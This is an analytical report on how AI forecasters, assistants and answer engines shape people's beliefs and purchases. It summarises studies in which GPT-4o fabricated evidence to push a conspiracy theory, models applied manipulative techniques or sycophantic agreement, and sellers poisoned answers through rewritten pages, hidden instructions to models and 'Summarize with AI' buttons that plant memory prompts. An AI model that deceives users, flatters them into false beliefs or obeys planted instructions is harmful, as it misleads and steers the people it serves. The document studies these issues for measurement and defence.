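*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole design, called Scientist AI, around the same concern. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published forecasts never serve as a reward. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how accurate their forecasts proved after release. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if it published a given forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. The paper gives a mathematical argument for the design and sets requirements for it, but does not report a working system.

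### Is influence a problem if nothing rewards it?

These designs are based on the view that influence is dangerous only when the forecaster is rewarded for it, and there is a good argument for this. A forecaster's unrewarded effects on the world have no consistent direction, and some cancel out. A reward makes them all push towards whatever raises the score, and a more capable system will find more ways to push. A rule against training on users' reactions would address the reward directly and leave people free to act on useful forecasts.

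But influence can do great harm even when the forecaster isn't rewarded for it. After retraining, the bank's forecaster honestly predicts a 50% chance of failure, and the bank then fails half the time. A false forecast of 0% would have cut the failure rate to 5%. Removing the reward for steering keeps the forecast honest, but someone still has to decide whether to publish it. Central banks and rating agencies have faced this decision for decades.

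Even if a company removes this reward from training by using fixed data, it can still win customers because its published forecasts came true. If customers and investors favour the companies with the best records, they select for accuracy after release, which is what Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to do. This selection rewards skill as long as forecasts barely affect events, but if forecasters gain more power, it will also reward steering, even if no company intends it.

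### How accurate and widely used are AI forecasters?

By late 2026, AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on standard questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024.

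AI systems are less reliable on conditional questions, which could remove some of the feedback. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and that in November experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters.

The evidence on how AI forecasts are used is mostly anecdotal. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast that the company FutureSearch produced in five minutes, and meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such a system profits by predicting better than the market, but if its forecasts were public and influential, it could also profit by buying first and publishing afterwards. Some AI forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts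 and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities from FutureSearch and two other companies, Mantic and Preseen, next to those of human experts.

These tournaments and trading results measure accuracy or profit, not whether a forecast changed an event. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) is about detecting such effects, and treats the chance of an outcome as depending on both the facts of the case and the prediction. The cleanest way to estimate the effect would be to publish forecasts on a random half of questions and withhold the rest. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often the predicted events happen would take about 1,560 questions in each half, by the sample-size formula used for assistants. The investigator would also have to sort questions in advance by the expected direction of the effect, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

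Such a test could still understate the combined influence of AI forecasters. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, FutureSearch put the chance at 7% and Preseen at 8.8%. Withholding one company's forecast changes little if readers can get nearly the same number from another. Hardt and colleagues show that if ten identical firms share an audience equally, each has at most a tenth of a monopolist's power, but if they collude, together they have all of it. Forecasters built on the same few language models might move people in the same direction without colluding.

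## How can informing people be told apart from manipulating them?

Performative power measures how far an assistant moves people, regardless of whether it corrects a mistake or plants one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an American who was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory. It gave made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the researchers revealed the deception and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, the participant's confidence fell to 10%. The correction moved the participant 89 points and the deception 50, so by distance alone the correction looks like the greater exercise of power.

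Four tests could tell the two conversations apart: whether the user's belief became more accurate, whether the change depended on the evidence, whether the assistant used fair methods, and whether the user would endorse the change on reflection.

### Four tests of the same conversation

Accuracy is easy to score when someone knows the answer. The participant's error, measured by Brier loss, rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in the first conversation and fell to 0.01 in the second. But accuracy doesn't measure how the participant came to the belief. If GPT-4o had invented a study discrediting chemtrails, the participant would have reached the right belief through the same kind of deception.

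A belief change tracks the truth if it depends on the evidence, so that it would have been different if the facts had been different. The rise to 99% fails this test because GPT-4o had instructions to argue for the theory whatever the facts were. The correction comes closer to passing because it targeted particular claims for being false.

The wider trial shows how much the operator's instructions can matter. In the first of four experiments, people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the researchers told the model to promote the theory and fell by 12.1 points when they told it to debunk the theory. The evidence about the theories was the same for both groups, so the instruction determined whether belief rose or fell.

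Debunking made people's beliefs more accurate, but its effect may not have depended on whether the theories were true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so a model that denied every conspiracy theory would have done just as well. To test this, researchers would have to include true theories, such as the tobacco companies' concealment of the dangers of smoking, and check whether belief in those rises.

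Judging the process means looking at the assistant's methods instead of the result. GPT-4o's fabricated evidence clearly fails this test, while the correction gave reasons and came with an admission that the earlier conversation had been misleading. The test works even on questions where nobody knows the answer. But people have to agree on which methods are unfair, and an appeal to fear, for example, may be manipulation or a sensible warning.

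The participant's final 10% suggests that they did not endorse the rise to 99% once they knew how it had happened. Approval before that point would have been weak evidence. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory higher than the arguments against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and they gained more trust in AI after hearing arguments for one. Approval after a correction isn't neutral evidence either, because the correction is also persuasive. In that experiment, the correction left people 5.8 points less confident in their theory than before they spoke to the AI.

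### True statements can mislead

An obvious safeguard is to require the assistant to say only true things. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third experiment by telling standard GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments. Compared with the second experiment, which used the same model without that instruction, the share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those conversations raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while debunking remained about as effective. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

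Some models seem to have a similar constraint built in. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An investigator can't assume that a given model will deceive people on request, or that it will refuse.

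The truth-constrained model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of its conversations where its claims were most accurate. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. The chatbots in the e-book trial did something similar when they attached most of their caveats to unsponsored books.

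A selective message can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows how the sender selects. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Suppose an assistant's operator earns a commission on 100 savings products, 30 of which suit a particular user. The user can't tell which, and buys a product only if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. With no further information, that chance is 30% for every product, so the user buys none. A user who knew which products were suitable would buy those 30.

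The operator can do better by designing a check that all 30 suitable products pass, along with 30 of the unsuitable ones. The assistant truthfully reports which products passed. The user works out that the chance of a passed product being suitable is

30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

and buys all 60. Every statement was true and the user made no mistake, but half the purchases are unsuitable.

The user's beliefs are also more accurate than before. The average Brier loss falls from 0.21, when the user gives every product a 30% chance of being suitable, to 0.15, when they give 60 products a 50% chance and 40 products no chance. If the baseline is the user's starting point, the operator has informed them. The steering shows only when the baseline is what the assistant could have told them, which would have reduced the loss to zero. The evidence test leads to a similar conclusion. With full information,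 the user would buy every suitable product and no unsuitable ones, whereas the operator's check leads them to buy 43% of the unsuitable ones. The right baseline for selective messages is therefore an assistant that passes on all the relevant evidence it has.

### Trials that measured knowledge

People generally seem to learn from assistants when they use them to look things up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with both tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the trials, this held even when the researchers had prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. An assistant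 can evidently argue for a conclusion and still teach people accurate facts.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in the United States on crime rates and vaccine safety. People using ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet resources, and about as much as people using Google. But in an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, Californian voters who could ask a chatbot based on the official voter guide about the 2024 ballot measures answered in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide. They were also less overconfident.

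How an assistant should influence people's beliefs is harder to say when there is little evidence yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who already suspected a conspiracy talked to a model that had been instructed to reduce that belief. Their belief fell by about 7 points more than among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts.

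Almost nothing was public about the motives of Trump's attacker, and the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution than it does with older theories. People became less confident that there was a conspiracy, but their trust in the official explanation did not measurably rise. That seems about right when so little is known, because people can doubt there was a plot without being sure there wasn't one.

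The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, following a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about that attempt. But debunking theories about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later, though it did seem to lower general conspiracy beliefs slightly.

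### Questions with no agreed answer

Nobody can score a view on tax reform for accuracy, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

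Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting rules, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 US participants to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of participants discussed a policy topic with their model, and the rest discussed travel. The models were only discussion partners, whereas in the political persuasion trials researchers had told models which side to take.

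Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The p-values don't show that the match was close on any particular proposal.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average person's rating moved by 0.94 points out of 10 on political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably people answering the same question slightly differently the second time, so these averages overstate the effect of the conversations.

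The six models shifted people's opinions in similar ways, and no differences between them remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. On these topics, replacing one developer's model with another's might change average opinion very little. This result does not show how a system prompt that favours one side would affect opinion.

The standard deviation of people's views, a measure of disagreement, fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, though the rise was not quite significant compared with the group that discussed travel (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not measurably change after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than political opponents to tell people what they wanted to hear, though they did not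 test this. If so, an assistant could match the polls on average while making individual users more extreme.

They advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the company that makes the model. A model might produce the same shifts as a poll without helping people deliberate. It could also do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact the participants never heard, and training would penalise it for being more informative. The polls also have weaknesses, since someone has to choose the experts and briefing materials, and results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration partly for that reason.

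### Manipulative methods and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, distinguishes harm in how someone is influenced (process harm) from harm in what they come to believe or do (outcome harm). Trying to deceive someone is a process harm even if the attempt fails. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, however, covers only practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

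The paper reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. In each study, one group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was given no such instructions and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign. The petition, campaign and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that.

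In the policy conversations, an automated judge looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. But the two models did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

The manipulative instructions did have some effect on the other topics. More people strengthened their existing view about an investment, and more reversed their preference between two supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the cues caused these changes.

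People were less likely to change their minds in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

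The cards were also one-sided, so comparing a conversation with them shows what the conversation adds to slanted reading. This comparison would understate the conversation's effect relative to a neutral source. In the health studies, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened existing preferences in fewer people than the cards did.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similarly weak link between manipulative language and belief change in everyday advice. For their benchmark, Puppet, 1,035 people in the US and UK talked to GPT-4o about a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, which could be beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

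The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief moved. The exception, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Language models did better at predicting belief change directly. Four models were given the transcript and the person's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. That is still too weak to replace a trial with people. The best model, GPT-4o, had a root-mean-square error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. Some of the models' success may also come from having the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 can hardly move up.

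*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the process without human participants, using 3,000 simulated user messages. It scores whether a model corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user and respects unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would have hidden this weakness. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a score to maximise.

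Developers could use tests like these to find deceptive or disrespectful replies before release. But the results from DeepMind and Puppet suggest that counting such replies is a poor way to estimate how far an assistant can steer people. An assistant's attempts to deceive people would still be wrong even if they had little effect on beliefs.

### Do users endorse it?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgments away from the values they hold, or leads them to act against those values. Transcripts seldom show what users truly value or do next, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each relevant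 conversation on a scale from none to severe.

Severe potential was rare, with Anthropic estimating it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would still mean about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

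Claude seldom needed to pressure users. When users' beliefs became distorted, Claude had most often agreed with something they already suspected, such as that colleagues were conspiring against them. It rarely fabricated claims outright. Users also asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative, or exactly what to write to the partner, and usually accepted the answer. A detector that looks for hidden agendas or pressure would miss many of these cases.

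Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. The method partly explains this drop, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for. But approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

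Someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to object to the conversation that convinced them of it. Users' ratings are therefore least reliable where the accuracy test matters most, and an operator that trains an assistant on those ratings may reward it for misleading people. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that score replies during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. The model's scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

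The people who left ratings may also differ from other users, and the study did not compare two versions of Claude. It shows how often risky conversations occur but does not bound performative power. A better test of endorsement would randomly assign users to different versions, then tell them weeks later what each version was designed to do and ask whether they stood by their decisions.

### A report in three parts

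An investigator could still report the total distance that people's beliefs moved, but report separately how much of that movement brought them closer to what the evidence supports. Suppose the investigator tests an update to an assistant on 100 questions that its users often ask. Before the trial, independent experts set aside the questions that have no agreed answer. For each remaining question, they state how probable the evidence makes the claim in question. The trial then compares users' average belief in each claim under the current version and under the update.

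A shift in average belief counts as towards the evidence until it reaches the experts' figure, and as away from the evidence beyond that. If the experts' figure for a claim is 70% and the update moves average belief from 20% to 90%, 50 points are towards the evidence and 20 are away from it. Any shift on a question with no agreed answer goes into a third category.

| Average movement per question, in percentage points | Update A | Update B |
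|---|---|---|
| Towards the evidence | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Away from the evidence | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| No agreed answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Both updates have the same total, but A mostly informs people and B mostly misleads them. Because these are averages, grouping users in advance, here by their starting belief, would again help catch changes that cancel out.

The questions should include both true and false claims of each kind. Otherwise, an assistant that dismisses every health scare, including real ones, could look well informed. The report would also need to measure how the assistant changes people's minds, for example by the share of its claims that are false, because update A could have moved people towards the evidence by inventing studies. For questions with no agreed answer, the report could state which side gained and whether views spread further apart, and compare the shifts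 with those in a recent deliberative poll, if there is one. Most purchases would also belong in this category, since experts can't settle matters of taste such as which novel someone should prefer.

The experts' sorting would be the most contested part of the report. An operator whose update had misled people about a medicine would have a strong incentive to argue that the evidence was unsettled, because that would move the result from the second row to the third. Publishing the questions and the experts' figures before the trial would make that argument harder to raise afterwards.

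## How much of an answer engine's influence can outsiders capture?

Outsiders as well as the operator can change an answer engine's answers, because the engine writes them from web pages that sellers, campaigners and publishers control. If a mattress company edits its website and the engine starts recommending its mattresses, the company has steered the engine's users without any access to the engine.

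### How a page gets into an answer

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, surveys 45 studies and breaks the process into steps. The engine first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it retrieves a set of pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and cites some of them. The chance that an answer cites a given page is therefore

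Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved, given a search) × Pr(cited, given retrieval)

Any of the three can be low. In one audit in the survey, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it retrieved.

Shopping answers are probably more open to outsiders than most. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found that ChatGPT sent search queries for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum's company, Aiso Boost, works on brands' visibility in AI answers.

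*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways for sellers to influence an answer engine. A seller can rewrite its own site, or place posts, reviews and articles on other sites that engines often retrieve, such as Reddit. Either way, the text has to resemble users' questions closely enough for the engine to retrieve it, and then has to influence the model's answer. Because the engine passes only the top few pages to the model, a small gain in ranking can move a page above the cut-off and into many answers at once.

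### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting web content so that answer engines cite or recommend it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in a paper released in November 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five in nine ways.

Marketers often cite the paper as showing that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%. Martinez traces the figure mainly to one technique, adding quotations, which raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2% (the measure gives more weight to earlier passages). The researchers had already given the model the page, so the result does not show that a page is 40% more likely to be retrieved or clicked. The five pages' shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. Adding citations raised the fifth-ranked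 page's share by 115%, while the top-ranked page's share fell by 30%.

Martinez is highly confident that rewriting a page can change an answer once the engine has retrieved it. The page's relevance to the question and its position among the retrieved pages matter most. General techniques transfer poorly. In the C-SEO Bench benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a significant gain, and the gains shrank as more sites adopted the same technique. No study in the survey found a technique that made pages lastingly easier to find across several engines.

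Some rewriting even backfires, since a change that makes a page more persuasive to the model can also make the page less likely to reach it. SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the retrieval stage, found that optimizing a page's main text made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited.

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) found similarly modest effects in shopping. They collected 13,746 product requests, paired each with ten Amazon listings, and had language models rewrite one listing while keeping it factual. With a simple one-sentence instruction, the rewritten listing moved between 0.57 places up and 0.36 places down the ranking on average, depending on the model that rewrote it. Of fifteen popular rewriting strategies, such as adopting an authoritative tone, only four did better than the simple instruction. Instructions that the researchers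 tuned automatically did much better than all fifteen.

### Why one test isn't enough

An answer engine can cite different sources each time it is asked the same question. In a study of four engines over 45 days, the overlap between the sources cited on different days was about 0.34 to 0.42 (the number of shared sources divided by all the distinct sources cited across the two days). At that overlap, two answers citing ten sources each would share five or six. Answers less than 24 hours apart differed about as much, so most of the variation was probably chance and not a gradual change in the engines. Rewording a question can also change the sources. When Wen, Zhang and colleagues paraphrased 30 questions, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of websites every time.

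Martinez therefore treats visibility as a distribution. If an engine recommends a product in 30% of its answers, a single test has a 70% chance of missing it. The survey mentions seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, but eight runs leave a standard error of 16 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 runs with each version of the page, by the sample-size formula used earlier for trials of assistants.

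### Getting unsuitable products recommended

Making a product more visible is harmless if it suits the user. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting can promote products that don't suit the user. They wrote 600 shopping requests covering six kinds of product, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect candidate products and sources. GPT-5.5 then identified each user's requirements and judged how well every candidate met them, and people checked 60 cases.

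For each request, the researchers chose three products that were worse than the best match or failed one of the requirements. They rewrote one seller-controlled page for one of these products at a time, in 22 ways built from seven techniques. Three change the content by claiming that the product meets a requirement it fails, leaving out a drawback, or adding praise that has little to do with the request. Two make claims look better supported by presenting the seller's text as independent or adding references that prove nothing. The last two target the model by making the product more prominent in the text or including instructions to the model.

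A rewritten page might do better because it is tidier, so the researchers also wrote a truthful version of each page. This version used the same ten-line layout but made only supported claims and kept the important drawback. The difference in results between the truthful and manipulative versions shows what the manipulation added. The table gives the share of cases in which the unsuitable product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic kinds of manipulation.

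| Model | Truthful rewrite | Manipulative rewrite | Manipulative rewrite with the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The largest increase, 83.2 percentage points, came from one kind of rewriting on Devstral. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

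The manipulation rarely pushed good products out of the top three. On average, the share of lists that included a best match fell by about three percentage points or less, so a careful user who compared all three recommendations could still choose well. But Gemma's first recommendation failed one of the user's requirements in 76% of cases, up from 17% with the truthful rewrite. In those cases, a purchasing agent that automatically bought the first recommendation would buy an unsuitable product.

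The test begins after retrieval. Each model received the same products and sources every time, with only one page changed, so the researchers could attribute any difference to that page. In a live search, other pages would have changed too. The drawback is that the results apply only when an engine has retrieved the seller's page, and SAGEO Arena suggests that rewriting a page can make retrieval less likely. The researchers also tested models that anyone can download, not the complete commercial engines that most people use.

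The best of five defences made the model check important claims against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking the products. On Qwen, it cut the unsuitable product's rate by 39.2 points, a little over half of what the manipulation had added. Telling models to ignore instructions in the sources made little difference, because most of the rewrites distorted the evidence rather than adding instructions. Asking Qwen to justify its recommendations made its results slightly worse.

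### Paid networks and planted memories

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial operation in China. They paid a vendor for two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other companies those accounts promoted, looked for signs of coordination such as copied titles, and found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Many posed as news outlets or experts. The median account on Bilibili, the main platform studied, had nine followers, so the articles evidently depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers.

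The researchers then asked nine assistants, from China and the United States, the shopping questions that the articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including likely copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that names the client raises it to 20%, though this broadest category also contains genuine coverage of the clients. All nine assistants cited pages in the broadest category, but ChatGPT cited none in the two narrower ones.

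In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. The 52% figure does not show that the articles worked, since some clients may be well known without them. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to be named, which is evidence against a simple link between spending and influence. Baidu's Wenxin repeated a ranking from the network that put one client at the top of the bicycle market, while Google's AI Overviews named an established rival and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

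China's national consumer-rights broadcast gave a more direct demonstration in March 2026. A paid service planted content that got major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product within days. Only the planted content could have caused those recommendations, but an invented product may be easier to promote than an ordinary brand because there is no competing information about it.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence assistants without relying on search. "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites open the visitor's assistant with a hidden instruction to remember the company and favour it later. Free tools make these buttons easy to add. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* recounts one of Microsoft's scenarios, in which a chief financial officer clicks such a button and weeks later asks the assistant to recommend a cloud provider.

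Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, according to the security company Aviatrix. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, perhaps because prompts were mistaken for companies. These are counts of attempts, and they don't show how often an assistant's recommendation changed.

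### Do buyers follow?

There is very little evidence on whether GEO changes what people buy. Martinez has very low confidence that citation scores predict clicks, purchases or revenue. The most careful study in the survey followed one website that had optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to the site rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the pages it had not optimized also rose, to 3.5 times, because ChatGPT was growing. After accounting for that growth, the researchers estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82. But when they repeated the analysis with made-up start dates, they found differences this large often enough (p = 0.16) that the result is only suggestive.

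Within a single engine, answers that cite a brand's own site are more likely to mention the brand. Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompts and found that these answers mentioned the brand more often by 40 percentage points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. These figures measure what the engine writes, not what readers do. Evidence linking recommendations to purchases has to come from other studies, such as the browsing records described earlier, which linked assistants' recommendations to later searches for the brand.

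### Measuring an outsider's power

The definition of performative power can cover outsiders if its action set is simply replaced with the content an outsider could publish while the operator changes nothing.

As with an operator, the result depends heavily on what the action set includes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Humanity's Last Choice* about GEO benchmarks, where one method may be allowed to rewrite a whole page and another only to add a short passage. A higher score may then reflect greater freedom to edit rather than greater skill. An investigator could report one figure for a seller's truthful edits to its own site and another for everything the seller could do, including buying articles and inventing reviews.

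The outsider affects users only by changing the answers they receive. For a yes/no purchase, if people respond to a recommendation in much the same way,

change in purchases = change in the chance of a recommendation × reliance

where reliance is how much more likely a user is to buy the product because the answer recommends it.

Suppose 100,000 people each ask an engine which air purifier to buy, and the engine retrieves one seller's page for 20% of them. With a truthful page, 5% of those answers recommend the seller's product. With a manipulative page, 75% do, which is close to the rates in *SafeGEO*. Assume that the engine never recommends the product without retrieving the page. The chance of a recommendation then rises from 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% to 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. If reliance is 0.10, the share of people who buy the product rises by

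0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014

or 1,400 people.

The operator could have the engine recommend the product in every answer, a rise of 99 points that would add 9,900 buyers. The seller can therefore capture 14/99, or about a seventh, of the operator's power over this purchase. Reliance cancels out of that fraction, so an investigator could estimate the fraction from the engine's answers without observing any buyers. The number of people affected does depend on reliance. If an agent made the purchases and users reversed only 10% of them, reliance would be 0.90 and the same page would add 12,600 buyers.

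The 20% retrieval rate and the 0.10 reliance are invented, and neither is easy to measure. If the manipulation also cut the retrieval rate to 15%, the gain would fall from 1,400 buyers to 1,025. To estimate reliance, researchers could randomly give people answers based on either the truthful or the manipulative page, let them choose a product to receive, and explain the experiment afterwards.

An outsider can't have more power than the operator if the operator's action set includes every answer the outsider could bring about. But the set may leave some of those answers out. For example, if it includes only what OpenAI's published rules allow, it excludes covertly promoting products, yet a seller might still get its product into ChatGPT's answers by planting articles. An operator with strict rules could therefore have little measured power while outsiders have a lot through its engine, so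 an investigator would have to measure both.

C-SEO Bench suggests that rival sellers may also cancel out one another's gains. A vendor that publishes for hundreds of clients is in a stronger position because it can influence many kinds of purchase at once.

### Ordinary marketing or hidden influence?

GEO can make answers better, for example when a seller adds a missing measurement or explains who a product is for. When Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to flag misleading listings, manipulation carried a penalty and the automatically tuned rewrites moved towards honest descriptions. They conclude that, under this simple defence, the gains from GEO reflect real improvements in content. *SafeGEO* offers some support too, since truthful rewrites gave unsuitable products almost no advantage over the original pages on two of its three main models, and about two points on the third.

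The argument is weaker for selective truth, where text is accurate but incomplete. One of the realistic rewrites in *SafeGEO* left out a drawback of an unsuitable product and made the product more prominent, without adding a false claim. It raised the product's rate on Gemma from 3.4% to 80.8%.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues accept that GEO is not harmful in itself, but object that its commercial purpose is hidden. Readers can discount a labelled advertisement, but not a paid article that an engine has turned into a sentence of apparently neutral advice. Companies that conceal their motives may also do better than those that advertise openly, which would push others to conceal theirs. Tang and colleagues follow the Chinese rule that people must be able to recognise advertising, under which an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if everything in it is true.

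Martinez proposes four tests that separate the two kinds of GEO fairly well. A rewrite should keep the facts and their qualifications, use evidence that others can verify, contain no hidden instructions to the model, and disclose its commercial purpose without inventing faults in competitors. A seller who improves an honest product page passes. The Chinese network fails at least the last test. The hidden instructions that Microsoft found fail at least the last two.

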